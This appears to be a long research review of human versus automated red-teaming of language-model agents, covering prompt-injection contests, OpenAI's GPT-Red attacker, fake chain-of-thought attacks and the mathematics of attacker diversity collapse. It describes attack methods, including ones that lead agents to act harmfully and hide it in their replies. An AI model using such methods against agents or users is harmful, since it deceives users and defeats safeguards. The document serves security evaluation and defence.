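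Automated attacks added nothing on the two strongest models, GPT‑5.5 and Claude Opus 4.7, but the automated attackers had never practised on either. The researchers only replayed attacks that those attackers had developed against other models, whereas people attacked both models directly and watched how they responded. The result therefore shows that the automated attacks did not transfer well enough to add anything, but not what the same attackers would have found if they had trained on these two models.

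We can't calculate how many scenarios only the experts broke, because the paper doesn't report how many the automated attackers broke between them. Some results suggest that people contributed a lot. Against Claude Haiku 4.5 without the defence, the reinforcement-learning attacker succeeded in 5.6% of tests on a similar but larger set of tasks, while people broke 41 of 42 scenarios. But the 5.6% is an average over three fixed attacks with learned endings, while the 41 includes every scenario broken by any of 386 strategies. The other automated attacker may also have broken many of the 41.

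One result suggests that the automated search stopped well short of the best attack. Against GPT‑5.4 mini with the defence, the agents' best attack designed for images succeeded on 4.0% of a larger set of banking and office tasks. An attack designed for plain text, turned into an image without further changes, succeeded on 21.3%. The image search had targeted this same defence but missed the more effective attack. A tester who ran only that search would have measured a success rate about five times lower than an already available attack achieved.

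### What a fair comparison would hold equal

A fair comparison would have to settle skill, time, money, queries, information and the judge in advance. Skill is the hardest to equalise because there is no common scale for measuring it in people and programs. Testers can instead recruit people who resemble the adversary they worry about, publish a result for each person, and name the exact attacker model and its setup. They can also randomly assign people to work by hand or with an automated attacker, which would remove the self-selection in the Crucible data.

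A comparison of human and automated attackers can't give both the same time, money and queries. The experts in the study by Zhang and colleagues submitted about 20 strategies an hour, at roughly $7 per strategy. At that pace, one expert would need 40 hours and about $5,500 to match the search attacker's 800 queries on a single scenario, and about $160,000 for all 29. Equalizing queries therefore gives people far more time and money, while equalizing money may give the automated attacker many times more attempts.

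Whether to compare human and automated attackers at equal queries or equal cost depends on the adversary. Equal queries make sense if the target blocks accounts after a few suspicious requests. For a criminal who can open as many accounts as they like, equal cost is probably more informative. Testers can cover both cases by publishing the number of scenarios broken at each query count and each cost in dollars, including the cost of training the automated attacker and of the staff who set it up.

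Human and automated attackers need the same number of independent attempts, whatever the budget. Chouldechova and colleagues liken mismatched success rates to a medical trial that compares two-year survival under a new treatment with three-year survival under the old one. The same kind of mismatch occurs if a scenario counts as broken when any of several hundred people succeeds, but the automated attacker gets only one run. Testers could compare one person with one run, or 20 people with 20 separate runs, as long as both sides have the same total budget.

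Having only 29 or 42 scenarios is also a serious problem. *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove* (2026) cites earlier warnings that small evaluations give wide uncertainty ranges and unreliable comparisons.

Equal information means that human and automated attackers get the same description of the target and its defences, and the same feedback after each attempt. Testers tend to brief people and machines differently. *On the Framing Effect of AI Red-Teaming Instructions* (2026) found that human red teamers usually evaluate an attack after making it, while automated attackers receive scores that steer them during the search. The instructions for automated attackers also mostly lack worked examples. An experiment could show people the same scores as the machine, and give the machine the same briefing and examples as the people. If a real adversary would have neither the scores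 nor the briefing, testers can run a second comparison without them.

A fair comparison requires the same judge for human and automated attacks, but that may not be enough. Chouldechova and colleagues note that some automated attacks draw garbled replies, which judges tend to mistake for successes, so a judge that is accurate on human attacks can overcount the successes of automated ones. They recommend measuring and reporting the judge's errors separately for each attack method. A program that checks whether the agent sent the money avoids much of this problem, but the contest's checking program sometimes made mistakes. Human judges then ruled on entrants' appeals, but someone would have to appeal on behalf of an automated attacker.

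The most useful result to publish would be a list of the scenarios that human and automated attackers each broke, with the kind of attack that worked, because success rates alone don't show how much the two sets of scenarios overlap. If people keep breaking scenarios that the automated attacker misses after many separate runs, using kinds of attack it never tries, then the gap comes from the limited range of attacks it can find. If it catches up when given more runs, it hadn't made enough attempts.

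## GPT-Red and the prompt-injection contest

In July 2026, OpenAI reported that its automated attacker GPT‑Red succeeded on 84% of the scenarios in a test of indirect prompt injection, compared with 13% for people. The test was an internal copy of a public contest, the Indirect Prompt Injection Arena. Interpreting the two percentages requires knowing how that contest worked and how OpenAI turned people's attacks into a single score.

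### The contest

The security company Gray Swan ran the arena over three weeks in late 2025, with $40,000 in prizes. OpenAI, Anthropic, Meta and the UK government's AI Security Institute helped design it. *How Vulnerable Are AI Agents to Indirect Prompt Injections?* (Dziemian, Lin and colleagues, 2026) reports that 464 people made about 272,000 attempts on 13 models in 41 scenarios, and that 8,648 succeeded.

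In each scenario, an AI agent was partway through an ordinary job, and the entrant wrote text for one fixed spot in the material the agent was about to read. In one example, a user asked the agent to check for urgent emails, and the entrant controlled the body of a marketing email. The entrant's goal was to make the agent mark a message about a contract deadline as read and leave it out of the summary.

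An attack usually counted as successful only if the agent took the harmful action and its final reply showed no sign that anything had gone wrong. The reply mattered because a user who notices an attack can often limit the damage. A program checked the action, and a language model scored the reply. Thirty-two scenarios used both checks, seven used only the action check, and two used only the reply check.

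The concealment rule lowered the success rates considerably. Gemini 2.5 Pro took the harmful action in about 16% of attempts, but only about 53% of those attempts also passed the check on the reply. For Claude Opus 4.5, only 23.7% of the attempts that produced the harmful action passed the check, so its success rate would have been about four times as high without the rule.

With the rule in force, the success rate per attempt ranged from 0.5% for Claude Opus 4.5 to 8.5% for Gemini 2.5 Pro. These rates include attempts that entrants watched but never submitted for judging. Entrants submitted about a quarter of their attempts, and 12.8% of the submissions succeeded. In the main rounds, entrants beat Gemini 2.5 Pro in all 37 scenarios and Claude Opus 4.5 in 13.

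Entrants knew more than most real attackers would, since they saw the whole conversation and the exact action they had to cause. The organisers also asked developers to turn off their extra filters, and switched off step-by-step reasoning in most of the models. Dziemian and colleagues therefore describe the rates as an upper bound for attacks that get a single turn. That seems right given how much the entrants knew, but a more skilled or persistent attacker could still exceed the rates.

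### Who succeeded, and how often

The 50 most active entrants, about a tenth of the field, made roughly 88% of the attempts and had roughly 88% of the successes. Dziemian and colleagues take this as a sign that a few skilled people had a disproportionate influence, but persistence may explain it as well as skill does. If the 50 people with the most attempts were also the 50 with the most successes, they averaged about 4,800 attempts each, compared with about 80 for everyone else, and their success rate per attempt was about the same.

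Some individual entrants' results are clearer evidence of skill. One entrant wrote 63 nearly identical attacks that presented the agent's situation as a simulation, and these worked in 21 of the 41 scenarios and on nine models. An average over all 464 entrants is a poor measure of what this person could do, and a strategic adversary is more likely to resemble this person than the average entrant.

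For every model, total successes rose roughly linearly with the number of attempts. Dziemian (2026) writes in *Your AI Agent Can Be Compromised. You'd Never Know*, a summary for Gray Swan, that there was "no sign of a plateau" and that more effort always produced more breaks.

A straight line doesn't mean that entrants kept finding new weaknesses, because the organisers removed only exact duplicates and counted a reworded copy of a working attack as another success. People made about 12,000 attempts on Claude Opus 4.5 and succeeded about 60 times, but no attack worked in 24 of its 37 scenarios. More attempts on that model reliably produced more successes, but these may have come largely from scenarios where an earlier attack had already worked.

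### How OpenAI trained GPT‑Red

GPT‑Red started as a copy of GPT‑5.5. OpenAI's paper on the system describes training it by self-play, in which the attacker and the models it attacks train against each other. The company used about as much computing power as it spends on the reinforcement-learning stage of a recent production model. A round of training goes as follows:

1. The training system picks an ordinary task, such as a web search or a coding job, and a defender model to carry it out.
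2. It picks a place where an outsider could plausibly write, such as one search result or the body of an email, and a harmful goal, such as leaking private data.
3. GPT‑Red drafts an attack, tries it on the defender, looks at the result and revises the draft. It can also write code that tests many variants at once.
4. GPT‑Red submits one final attack. If the attack breaks the rules, for instance by changing something an outsider could not reach, the reward is zero.
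5. The defender meets the final attack and carries on with its task. GPT‑Red earns a reward if the defender does the harmful thing, and the defender earns one for resisting and finishing the user's task.
6. The training algorithm updates both models.

The defender must also finish the task, so it can't win by refusing everything. In early runs with a single defender, the attacker often settled on a narrow class of attacks, so OpenAI trained GPT-Red against many defenders with different weaknesses. Attacks that an early version found against one of nine defenders did not always work when OpenAI tried them on the other eight, which suggests that the attacker had learned to tailor its attacks to each defender.

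OpenAI also tested whether step 3 is worth the effort. It gave an untrained attacker model the same number of queries both as separate tries and as one sequence in which the model could learn from each reply. The sequence succeeded more often, and its advantage grew with the number of queries. By contrast, Nasr and colleagues' evolutionary search usually stopped improving early, so the value of a long run seems to depend on how well the attacker learns from its failures.

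### What 84% and 13% measure

OpenAI's post gives both figures as shares of scenarios, with GPT‑5.1 as the target, while the paper calls the measure an average attack success rate. The post does not state how many people contributed to the 13% figure, how many attempts either side made, or whether anyone could retry.

The contest's data show that 13% is too low to be the share of scenarios that the entrants broke between them. Gray Swan's benchmark of successful attacks includes 109 that worked on GPT‑5.1, with at most nine from any one scenario, so entrants must have broken GPT‑5.1 in at least 13 scenarios. The two main rounds had 37 scenarios in total, and GPT‑5.1 was included in only one round, so the entrants together broke at least 35% of its scenarios and possibly far more. Unless the copy differs from the original in its scenarios or rules, OpenAI must have counted some other way.

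The human figure of 13% is also higher than the success rate per attempt for any model in the contest, which never exceeded 8.5%. The 13% is probably an average over individual human-written attacks. OpenAI's paper says that each environment in the dataset came with a human-written attack, which the researchers replaced with a new one from GPT‑5.5 or GPT‑Red. If the figure is such an average, it is the chance that one human attack from the dataset works on GPT‑5.1, and some of those attacks may have been written for other models.

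GPT‑5.5's results fit this reading. When it had to write an attack without testing it on the target, it did about as well as people, even though contest entrants could watch the agent respond and try again, which should have given them an advantage. When OpenAI let GPT‑5.5 test its drafts on the target, its success rate rose substantially, and GPT‑Red's was higher still. Some of GPT‑Red's lead over people may therefore come from the chance to test and revise its attacks on GPT‑5.1 itself rather than from greater skill.

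Other conditions probably favoured GPT‑Red too:

- **Practice on the target:** GPT‑5.1 joined the contest for the second main round, and people made fewer attempts on it than on any other model. GPT‑Red had trained against a range of earlier OpenAI models.
- **Knowledge of the target:** The contest hid the models' names, so entrants didn't know which developer's model they were attacking.
- **Concealment:** OpenAI's description of its copy doesn't mention the rule that the agent's reply must hide the attack. If GPT‑Red's attacks didn't have to meet that rule, its task was much easier than the entrants' had been.

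The 84% is still impressive, because GPT‑Red had not trained on these scenarios or goals and found working text for most of them. The result is good evidence for the effort premise, that a trained attacker can search a fixed scenario thoroughly. It is weaker evidence that GPT‑Red outperforms people, because the human figure seems to describe a typical attack rather than what a determined person or group could achieve.

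The comparison also left out much of what a strategic adversary does, because the testers had already chosen the harmful goal, the target and the place where the attacker could write. OpenAI acknowledges in a footnote that people may find "novel scenarios or classes of attack not considered by GPT-Red". The company plans to continue human and outside red teaming, and says that GPT-Red has had less training on images, multi-turn attacks and jailbreaks. People have done well with multi-turn attacks, and the red teamers in the study by Li and colleagues mostly succeeded over several messages.

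### Why the 2025 comparison came out the other way

In Nasr and colleagues' contest, people broke more scenarios than the search attacker did. Part of this reversal of OpenAI's result comes from the scoring, which credited people with a scenario if any one entrant broke it. Under that rule, the human score in OpenAI's comparison would have been at least 35%.

The automated attackers also had very different training. The 2025 search attacker had not been trained on earlier attacks, while GPT‑Red had practised on many kinds of task and many defenders in a large training run. The two results are compatible, because several hundred people together can beat a simple search and a heavily trained attacker can beat a typical human attack. Neither study compared GPT‑Red with a crowd, or with a few experts who had the same access to the target.

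The models' capability probably also matters. *Capability-Based Scaling Laws for LLM Red-Teaming* (Panfilov et al., 2025) tested jailbreaks on more than 500 pairs of attacker and target models. More capable attackers succeeded more often, and success fell sharply once the target was more capable than the attacker. The paper suggests that human attackers, whose abilities stay roughly fixed, may become ineffective against future models.

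OpenAI's comparison fits that pattern, since GPT‑Red was built from GPT‑5.5 and attacked the older GPT‑5.1. But general capability can't be the whole explanation. OpenAI also compared GPT‑Red with an ordinary GPT‑5.5 on ten tasks that involved stealing data from a coding agent. Both could choose which task to attack and use what they learned on one task in the next. They made similar progress on the easy tasks, but GPT‑5.5 then stalled while GPT‑Red kept finding attacks. Since both started from the same model, the difference must come from GPT‑Red's additional training.

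A target's capability also doesn't reliably predict how well it resists attack. Across the arena's 13 models, Dziemian and colleagues found that scores on a hard science test were only weakly correlated with attack success (−0.31, which could easily be chance). Gemini 2.5 Pro and Kimi K2 both scored about 85% on the test, but people's attacks succeeded 8.5% of the time against Gemini and 4.8% against Kimi. Within the Claude family, however, the more capable models resisted better. Dziemian and colleagues conclude that a developer's training methods matter more than capability alone.

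The forecast about people also assumes that they work unaided. A criminal who uses a language model to write attacks gets better attacks whenever a better model becomes available. The relevant gap is then between the target and a criminal who combines their own judgement with the best tool they can get.

### A new class of attack that people already knew

OpenAI says an early version of GPT‑Red discovered a "novel class" of direct prompt injection, which the company calls fake chain of thought. Reasoning models write out their thinking before they answer, and the attack imitates that writing so that the target model mistakes the attacker's instructions for its own conclusions. The attack succeeded about 95% of the time on GPT‑5.1.

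OpenAI's paper calls the attack "novel" and explains in a footnote that it was new when GPT‑Red found it, but that other researchers discovered it at about the same time. People in the arena were also using the idea. Dziemian and colleagues sorted the contest's attempts into 27 strategies, and fake chain of thought, which appeared in 13,878 attempts, had the highest success rate, at 4.3%. These attacks were probably not identical to GPT‑Red's, because the arena tested indirect injections, mostly with the models' reasoning turned off.

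GPT‑Red's training led it to the same kind of attack that worked best for human entrants, which is some evidence for the reach premise. It also developed a far more effective version of that attack against GPT‑5.1. But one shared strategy doesn't show that GPT‑Red would find the other 26, or that it can find a kind of attack that people haven't thought of.

### Training GPT‑5.6 against GPT‑Red

After training GPT‑Red, OpenAI used it to write attacks for training its next model, GPT‑5.6. The results below come from the company's paper and post. The second column distinguishes new attacks, which GPT‑Red wrote while it could test them on the model, from stored attacks, which OpenAI replayed.

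| Test of GPT‑5.6 | Attacks | Share that succeeded |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Direct injections in unfamiliar environments | New, by GPT‑Red | 0.05% |
| Copy of the arena | New, by GPT‑Red | Under 4% |
| Fake chain of thought | Stored, from a trained attacker | 4.1% |
| Strong attacks, datasets and types of task kept out of training | Stored or generated for the test | 11% to nearly 50% |
| Human attacks from the arena | Stored, by people | None |

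The 0.05% figure applies to direct injections, whereas agents that read email and web pages mainly have to withstand indirect ones. The gap between the two seems to persist in later models. *GPT-6 Sol Scores 97.13% on Indirect Injection Defense* (Cross, 2026) reports that in OpenAI's tests, the company's GPT‑6 Sol resisted 99.99% of direct injections and 97.13% of indirect ones.

The 0.05% is also a rate per attempt, so 1,000 independent attempts would produce at least one success about 39% of the time.

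The fourth row is less reassuring than the others. To build part of this test, OpenAI ranked GPT‑Red's attacks by how often they worked, trained GPT‑5.6 on the weaker half and tested it on the stronger half. It also held back some datasets and all agentic coding tasks from training. GPT‑5.6 resisted between just over 50% and 89% of these attacks, depending on the test, a large improvement over its results early in training. OpenAI warns that errors in the labels keep any model from a perfect score.

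GPT‑Red finished training before GPT‑5.6 learned to resist it, which affects how to interpret all these figures. GPT‑Red could test drafts on GPT‑5.6 and revise them during an evaluation, but OpenAI doesn't report training it further against the new model. A real adversary can study GPT‑5.6 for as long as the model stays in use. The low rates show that GPT‑5.6 learned to withstand GPT‑Red, but they don't measure how well it would resist an attacker that had adapted to it.

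### What people have broken since

The best check on this kind of training would be to have skilled people write new attacks on the hardened model. *Insights into AI Agent Security from a Large-Scale Red-Teaming Competition*, from the US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), recommends contests for this purpose because real attackers tailor their methods to particular targets and defences. The human attacks that OpenAI reports trying on GPT‑5.6 were all old.

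Replaying old attacks is a much easier test to pass. Dziemian and colleagues reran 2,679 of the arena's successful attacks on all 13 models and found that success depended heavily on which model an attack had originally beaten. The 44 attacks that had beaten Claude Opus 4.5 worked between 44% and 81% of the time on each of the other models. None of the attacks that had beaten Qwen3 VL, one of the weaker models, worked on Claude Opus 4.5. Many attacks failed when rerun even on the model they had originally beaten.

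OpenAI's replay may not have included the strongest attacks. According to Dziemian's summary, Gray Swan gives each developer the attacks on its own models and on models with public parameters. Under that arrangement, OpenAI would not have received the attacks that beat Claude Opus 4.5.

Tests of another model, Reflection AI's Beam, show how far a fixed attack can fall short of a persistent attacker. In Reflection's *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026), a single fixed attack succeeded in 3.1% and 3.6% of cases on two sets of agent tasks. Gray Swan's automated attacker Shade, with up to 200 attempts per scenario, rarely succeeded on any one attempt but eventually broke most of its prompt-injection scenarios. The scenarios differed, so the gap can't be attributed entirely to persistence.

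The closest thing to a fresh human test of OpenAI's method is the study by Zhang and colleagues, in which experts broke GPT‑5.5 in 8 of 42 scenarios when it had no added defence. OpenAI had already trained GPT‑5.5 against GPT‑Red's predecessors, so skilled people could still beat a model hardened in this way. But the result can't show how people would do against GPT‑5.6, because those predecessors were weaker than GPT‑Red, and GPT‑Red itself could still break GPT‑5.5.

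PromptArmor sells another kind of outside test. Its *FrontierBreach* reports successful attacks on leading models from every provider in realistic business tasks. A program generates these attacks from methods that the company's researchers have seen in the real world. The attacks show that weaknesses remain, but not what people can find that GPT‑Red can't.

Gray Swan's contests could settle the question. The company repeated the arena several times in 2026, including in July and August, and in October it opened a larger contest called Indirect Prompt Injection Black. Kahn (2026) reports in *AI security company Gray Swan relaunches its red teaming contest* that Anthropic, Meta, Google DeepMind and Reflection AI are providing $300,000 in prizes, and that new scenarios will appear each week until 2 November. Entrants attack agents with their normal safeguards in place, which is closer to what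 a criminal would face than the original arena was. Kahn doesn't list OpenAI as a sponsor, so the contest may not include a model trained against GPT‑Red.

A contest would be informative about GPT‑Red only if it included such a model and the organizers published how many scenarios people broke and what kind of attack worked in each. GPT‑Red could then attack the same scenarios, and developers could learn what the training had missed by looking at the ones that only people broke.

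However, if few attacks succeed in such a contest, the hardened model may be hard to break, or the people who could break it may not have entered. Gray Swan's chief executive, Matt Fredrikson, told Kahn that attacking agents takes more technical skill than attacking chatbots did, and that fewer people are now both able and willing to do it. Organisers could help to distinguish the two explanations by including an older model with known weaknesses. If entrants quickly break the older model but fail on the new one, a shortage of skill becomes a less likely explanation.

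## Why a trained attacker repeats what works

GPT‑Red tended early on to settle on a narrow class of attacks, a problem researchers have had since the first trained attackers. When Perez and colleagues used their weakest penalty for drifting from the starting model, 78% of the attacker's questions contained the word "invisible". The attacker kept asking what the chatbot would do if it were invisible because that question tended to work.

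*Evolving Diverse Red-team Language Models in Multi-round Multi-agent Games* (Ma, Yang and colleagues, 2023) describes a similar case, in which an attacker trained against a fixed target asked about stealing in 54.7% of its questions and about killing in another 23.1%. The attacker in *Explore, Establish, Exploit* (2023) normally received extra reward for variety. Without that reward, it produced only a very narrow range of prompts, including one that just repeated the words "would" and "you".

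This narrowing, called diversity collapse, threatens the reach premise because an attacker can succeed often while missing whole kinds of attack that a person would try. It can happen because the training objective favours a narrow range of attacks, or because the objective favours a broad range but training never reaches it.

### The usual objective

Most trained attackers learn to balance success against staying close to the model they started as. In simplified form, the objective that *Curiosity-driven Red-teaming for Large Language Models* (2024) gives for an attacker is to maximise

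J(π) = E[R(x)] − β · KL(π ‖ π₀)

Here π is the attacker, which writes each possible attack x with probability π(x), and π₀ is the starting model. R(x) is the average reward for attack x. If the judge gives 1 for a success and 0 for a failure, R(x) is the attack's chance of success. KL is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which measures how far the attacker has moved from the starting model:

KL(π ‖ π₀) = Σ π(x) log(π(x) / π₀(x))

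The number β sets how heavily training penalizes the attacker for moving away from its original behavior. Suppose an attacker used translation in 5% of its attacks before training and uses it in all of them afterwards, with no other change. The divergence is log(1/0.05), or about 3. The penalty is then equivalent to losing 30 percentage points of success if β is 0.1, but only three points if β is 0.01.

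*On-Policy Self-Distillation with Sampled Demonstrations Reduces Output Diversity* (2026) derives the best possible attacker under this objective in a few steps:

1. The probabilities must sum to 1, so add a term for that constraint, with a multiplier λ: Σ π(x)R(x) − β Σ π(x) log(π(x)/π₀(x)) + λ(Σ π(x) − 1).
2. At the maximum, a tiny change to any one probability makes no difference, so the derivative with respect to each π(x) is zero: R(x) − β(log(π(x)/π₀(x)) + 1) + λ = 0.
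3. Rearrange: log π(x) = log π₀(x) + R(x)/β + a constant.
4. Take the exponential of both sides, and divide by the total Z so that the probabilities sum to 1.

The result is

π*(x) = π₀(x) · exp(R(x)/β) / Z

The best attacker therefore starts from each attack's original probability and multiplies it by a factor that grows exponentially with the reward. GX-Chen, Prakash and colleagues (2025), in *KL-Regularized Reinforcement Learning is Designed to Mode Collapse*, point out that Z cancels when comparing two attacks, a and b:

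π*(a) / π*(b) = (π₀(a) / π₀(b)) · exp((R(a) − R(b)) / β)

The exponential turns small differences in reward into very large differences in probability. If two outputs start out equally likely and their rewards differ by 0.1, the better one ends up more than 10^43 times as likely at a β of 0.001, a value GX-Chen and colleagues describe as common.

### Three kinds of attack

Suppose an attacker starts with three kinds of attack: role play, false claims of authority, and translation into another language. Attacks of the same kind are equally likely to succeed. The last two columns give the optimal shares according to the formula.

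| Kind of attack | Starting share | Success rate | Optimal share, β = 0.1 | Optimal share, β = 0.01 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Role play | 70% | 0.2 | 8% | Almost 0% |
| False authority | 25% | 0.5 | 59% | 0.02% |
| Translation | 5% | 0.6 | 32% | 99.98% |

At a β of 0.1, the attacker mostly uses false authority, which succeeds slightly less often than translation but started out five times as common. It would use the two equally often at a β of about 0.06, and as β falls further, translation quickly comes to dominate. *All Work And No Play Makes Jack a Dull Boy* (2026) derives the general rule that the attacker uses the best strategy nearly all the time once β is small compared with the difference in reward between that strategy and the next best.

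Reducing β from 0.1 to 0.01 raises the attacker's overall success rate only from 51% to 60%, yet it makes the attacker almost stop using false authority, which still works half the time. In 10,000 attacks, the attacker would try false authority about twice and succeed about once, while translation would succeed about 6,000 times.

A developer who read those results would naturally fix the weakness to translation attacks. If the fix worked perfectly, the same attacker's success rate would fall from 60% to about 0.01%, but a person who claimed false authority would still succeed half the time. Retraining the attacker from its original starting point would expose this remaining weakness, because claiming false authority would now be the most successful kind of attack. But the developer would have to know to retrain the attacker when its success rate fell.

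With the penalty, the optimum gives every possible output some probability, and *Adversarial Training for Process Reward Models* (2025) argues that this prevents collapse. In the example, however, false authority's share is about one attack in 4,400, too few to be much use to a tester.

### A narrow optimum or failed training

The optimum isn't always narrow. In the example, every false-authority attack works half the time, whatever its wording. Suppose instead that the target always responds to the same text in the same way, so that half of the false-authority texts always work and the other half never do. Every working text then earns a reward of 1, whichever kind of attack it is, so the attacker can maximise its reward without favouring any of them.

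In this case, as β approaches zero, the optimum approaches the starting attacker with its failures removed. *Binary Rewards and Reinforcement Learning* (Dymetman, 2026) calls this the filtered model. With the same starting shares and success rates as before, this model would use role play for about 47% of attacks, false authority for 42% and translation for 10%. Real targets probably fall between the two cases, because both chance and wording affect their replies.

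Training can miss the optimum even when it is broad. GX-Chen and colleagues trained a small language model to answer with either 1 or 2, and rewarded both answers equally. Under the formula, equal rewards leave the two answers in their original proportions. Yet in all but one run with the ordinary objective, the model ended up giving only one answer. In most of those runs the answer was 1, which the starting model already favoured, so a lopsided optimum may explain part of the collapse, but it can't explain the runs that settled on 2.

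One common explanation is that the objective is mode-seeking, meaning that it tends to concentrate on the few outputs that score best. (A mode is a peak in a probability distribution.) Dymetman shows that the objective can be rewritten as

J(π) = β log Z − β · KL(π ‖ π*)

The first term doesn't depend on the attacker, so training amounts to reducing the attacker's divergence from the optimum π*. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025), a textbook, explains that this kind of divergence penalises a model only where the model places probability. An attacker can therefore ignore one peak of the optimum with little penalty. If the optimum uses two kinds of attack equally often and the attacker drops one, it loses β log 2. When β is 0.01, that loss is equivalent to less than one percentage point of success.

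GX-Chen and colleagues object that this kind of mode-seeking affects models too simple to match the optimum, such as a single bell curve fitted to two peaks. A flexible enough model could match both peaks, and would then collapse only if the optimum were narrow. Dymetman answers that in practice a language model usually can't match the optimum exactly, and that a small β then favours success over variety. One of his examples compares a model that gives valid answers 93% of the time, in nearly the ideal mix, with a model that is valid 98% of the time but gives the same answer 88% of the time. The repetitive model scores higher once β is below about 0.06.

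The learning process adds a further push. Sinha, Elango and Liu (2026), in *Expected Return Causes Outcome-Level Mode Collapse in Reinforcement Learning*, analyse an idealised learner that maximises reward without a penalty. They find that the ratio between the probabilities of two outcomes, i and j, changes at the rate

d/dt log(pᵢ/pⱼ) = pᵢaᵢ − pⱼaⱼ

where a is an outcome's advantage, meaning how far its reward exceeds the current average. Suppose two kinds of attack always work and make up 30% and 20% of attempts, while the remaining 50% always fail. Both working kinds have an advantage of 0.5, but the more common one gets a push of 0.15 and the other only 0.10. The gap between them keeps widening, though more slowly as failures become rare, even though neither kind is better. A penalty for leaving the starting model works against this, but developers have to set it high enough.

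The right fix depends on the cause. If the optimum is narrow, longer or more careful training will only bring the attacker closer to it, so the developer has to change the reward or raise β. If the optimum is broad, better training could help.

### How GRPO works

Many developers train language models with group-relative policy optimisation (GRPO), which judges each output against others written for the same task. For an attacker, one update goes roughly as follows:

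1. The attacker writes a group of attacks, say 16, for the same harmful request.
2. The target replies to each one, and the judge gives 1 for a success and 0 for a failure.
3. The training program computes each attack's advantage by subtracting the group's average reward and dividing by the group's standard deviation. If four of the 16 attacks succeed, each success gets about +1.7 and each failure about −0.6.
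4. The program adjusts the attacker's parameters to make every token in the successful attacks more likely and every token in the failures less likely. It limits how far each update can profitably push a token's probability, and applies the penalty for drifting from the starting model.
5. The updated attacker writes the next group.

If all 16 attacks succeed or all 16 fail, every advantage is zero and the attacker learns nothing from the group. A lone success gets an advantage of almost 4, so training strongly reinforces a rare attack that works, but only if the attacker writes it.

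None of these steps rewards an attack for being different. If three of the four successes use role play and one uses translation, training reinforces role play three times as much in total as translation. *Beyond Mode Collapse* describes the result as a model that finds one good solution and stops exploring others.

### Three training runs

In November 2026, Tava tested whether this happens to attackers trained with GRPO (*Attacker Diversity Reduction in Adaptive LLM Red Teaming*). Bullwinkel and colleagues had earlier reported a loss of variety when an attacker and a defender trained together, and Tava tried to reproduce this with publicly available models. The attacker had 14 billion parameters, and the defender was a smaller model, Phi‑4‑mini. In each of 12 rounds, the attacker trained twice and the defender once. The attacker was rewarded only for success.

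To measure variety, Tava had the attacker write eight attacks for each of 26 harmful requests kept out of training. Another model converted each attack into a list of numbers, with similar texts getting similar numbers. Tava then calculated the average distance between attacks on the same request and divided it by the untrained attacker's average. A result of 1 means variety didn't change, and a lower one means the attacks became more alike.

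By the end of the three runs, diversity had fallen to 63%, 61% and 63% of its starting value. The share of requests on which the attacker's first attempt succeeded against the original defender had risen from 4% or less to between 58% and 85%.

In two runs, diversity rose before it fell, reaching 1.41 after the first update in one and 1.66 after the second update in the other. A developer who checked only early on could have concluded that training was making the attacks more varied.

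The mix of attacks changed too. Requests for the content in another form, such as a translation or a list, made up 65% of the untrained attacker's 20 successes, but only 16% of successes late in training. Fiction and hypothetical questions rose from none to 63%. In one run they reached 79%, but in another no kind of attack exceeded a third. Overall diversity fell by about the same amount in both runs, so the attacks within each kind must also have become more alike.

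Part of the measured loss of diversity arose because the attacks grew longer during training, and longer attacks tend to look more alike on this measure. When Tava compared attacks of similar length, the final figures were 0.68 to 0.72, a smaller but still substantial loss. Tava also chose when to stop after seeing that diversity had fallen below the study's threshold of 0.75 in every run, so the results look somewhat more certain than they are. How best to measure variety is a separate problem, because a distance between texts can miss differences in strategy.

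### Tracing the cause

A learning defender could cause the narrowing by blocking one attack after another until only a few still work. If so, an attacker facing a defender that never changes should keep its variety. A follow-up, *Tracing Attacker Diversity Reduction in Adaptive LLM Red Teaming* (Tava, 2026), compared three conditions: a defender that trained alongside the attacker, a frozen defender, and a learning defender with the attacker's learning rate halved.

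| Condition | Diversity at iteration 12 | Diversity at iteration 24 |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Co-trained defender | 0.89 | 0.55 |
| Frozen defender | 0.50 | 0.52 |
| Co-trained defender, half learning rate | 0.99 | 0.71 |

The attacker narrowed its range of attacks sooner against the frozen defender, so the narrowing doesn't require a defender that learns. Co-training seems to have delayed it by about six iterations. Slower learning delayed it further, partly because the attacker also took longer to succeed.

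Based on Tava's records, the narrowing appears to have begun with the reward. In all 72 updates from the three earlier runs, the successful attacks were more alike than the attacks as a whole, so an attacker that learned to imitate its successes would become less varied. In the new runs, an attack was also 10 to 15 percentage points more likely to succeed than other attacks on the same request if its closest match from the previous iteration had succeeded.

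In the last four iterations with the co-trained defender, between 83% and 88% of the attacker's training attacks began with the same four words. Late in training, attacks with the most common opening succeeded 62% of the time, and all others succeeded 52% of the time. These rates are close to those of translation and false authority in the example above, and here too the attacker mostly stopped using attacks that worked about half the time.

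The evidence for this explanation is limited. Tava ran each condition with only one random seed, and chance differences between runs can be large. The co-trained and frozen conditions had identical settings for the first two iterations, yet their diversity already differed by 0.16. The three earlier co-trained runs had diversity of 0.70 to 0.76 at the twelfth update, so the 0.89 in the table is unusually high. Averaging all four runs gives 0.76, which reduces the gap with the frozen condition from 0.40 to 0.27. Tava also decided to continue past iteration 12 after seeing the results up to that point.

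The attacker in the frozen condition may also have narrowed sooner because two very large early updates moved it far from its starting model. Large updates can't be the whole cause, since the attacker with the halved learning rate had none and still narrowed. The defender's updates were small, and a defender that learned faster might have had a different effect.

Tava didn't test whether changing the reward would restore variety, or whether rewarding a particular attack made it more likely. It also relied on a single automated judge, with no human check, so the attacker may have converged on attacks that fooled the judge rather than attacks that beat the defender. The study covered only single-message attacks by one attacker model on one defender, so it can't show how much the range of attacks would narrow for larger attackers that test and revise their drafts.

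### People repeat themselves too

People also reuse what works. Some of Anthropic's crowdworkers reused a template, and one arena contestant used 63 near-copies of the same attack. A criminal has even less reason to explore, because one reliable method may be enough. A trained attacker that repeats its best attack could therefore be a realistic model of a single adversary.

A developer doesn't know which adversary it will face. Suppose 20 people each use only one kind of attack from the earlier example, and their choices follow the starting shares of 70%, 25% and 5%. Each person is more repetitive than the trained attacker, but the chance that at least one of them uses false authority is 99.7%. At a β of 0.01, the trained attacker would have to write about 3,000 attacks to have an even chance of using it once.

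The crowd stays varied because one person's success doesn't change everyone else's habits. A trained attacker has a single set of parameters, so a success on one request can change how it attacks all the others. In Tava's follow-up, attacks on different requests also became more alike and shared the same dominant pattern.

A crowd's advantage depends on its members being different and working independently. The 20 people would have a 36% chance of missing translation, the most effective kind of attack. If they all read the same guide to jailbreaking, they might behave much like one person. A large group can also share a blind spot, as Anthropic's crowdworkers did.

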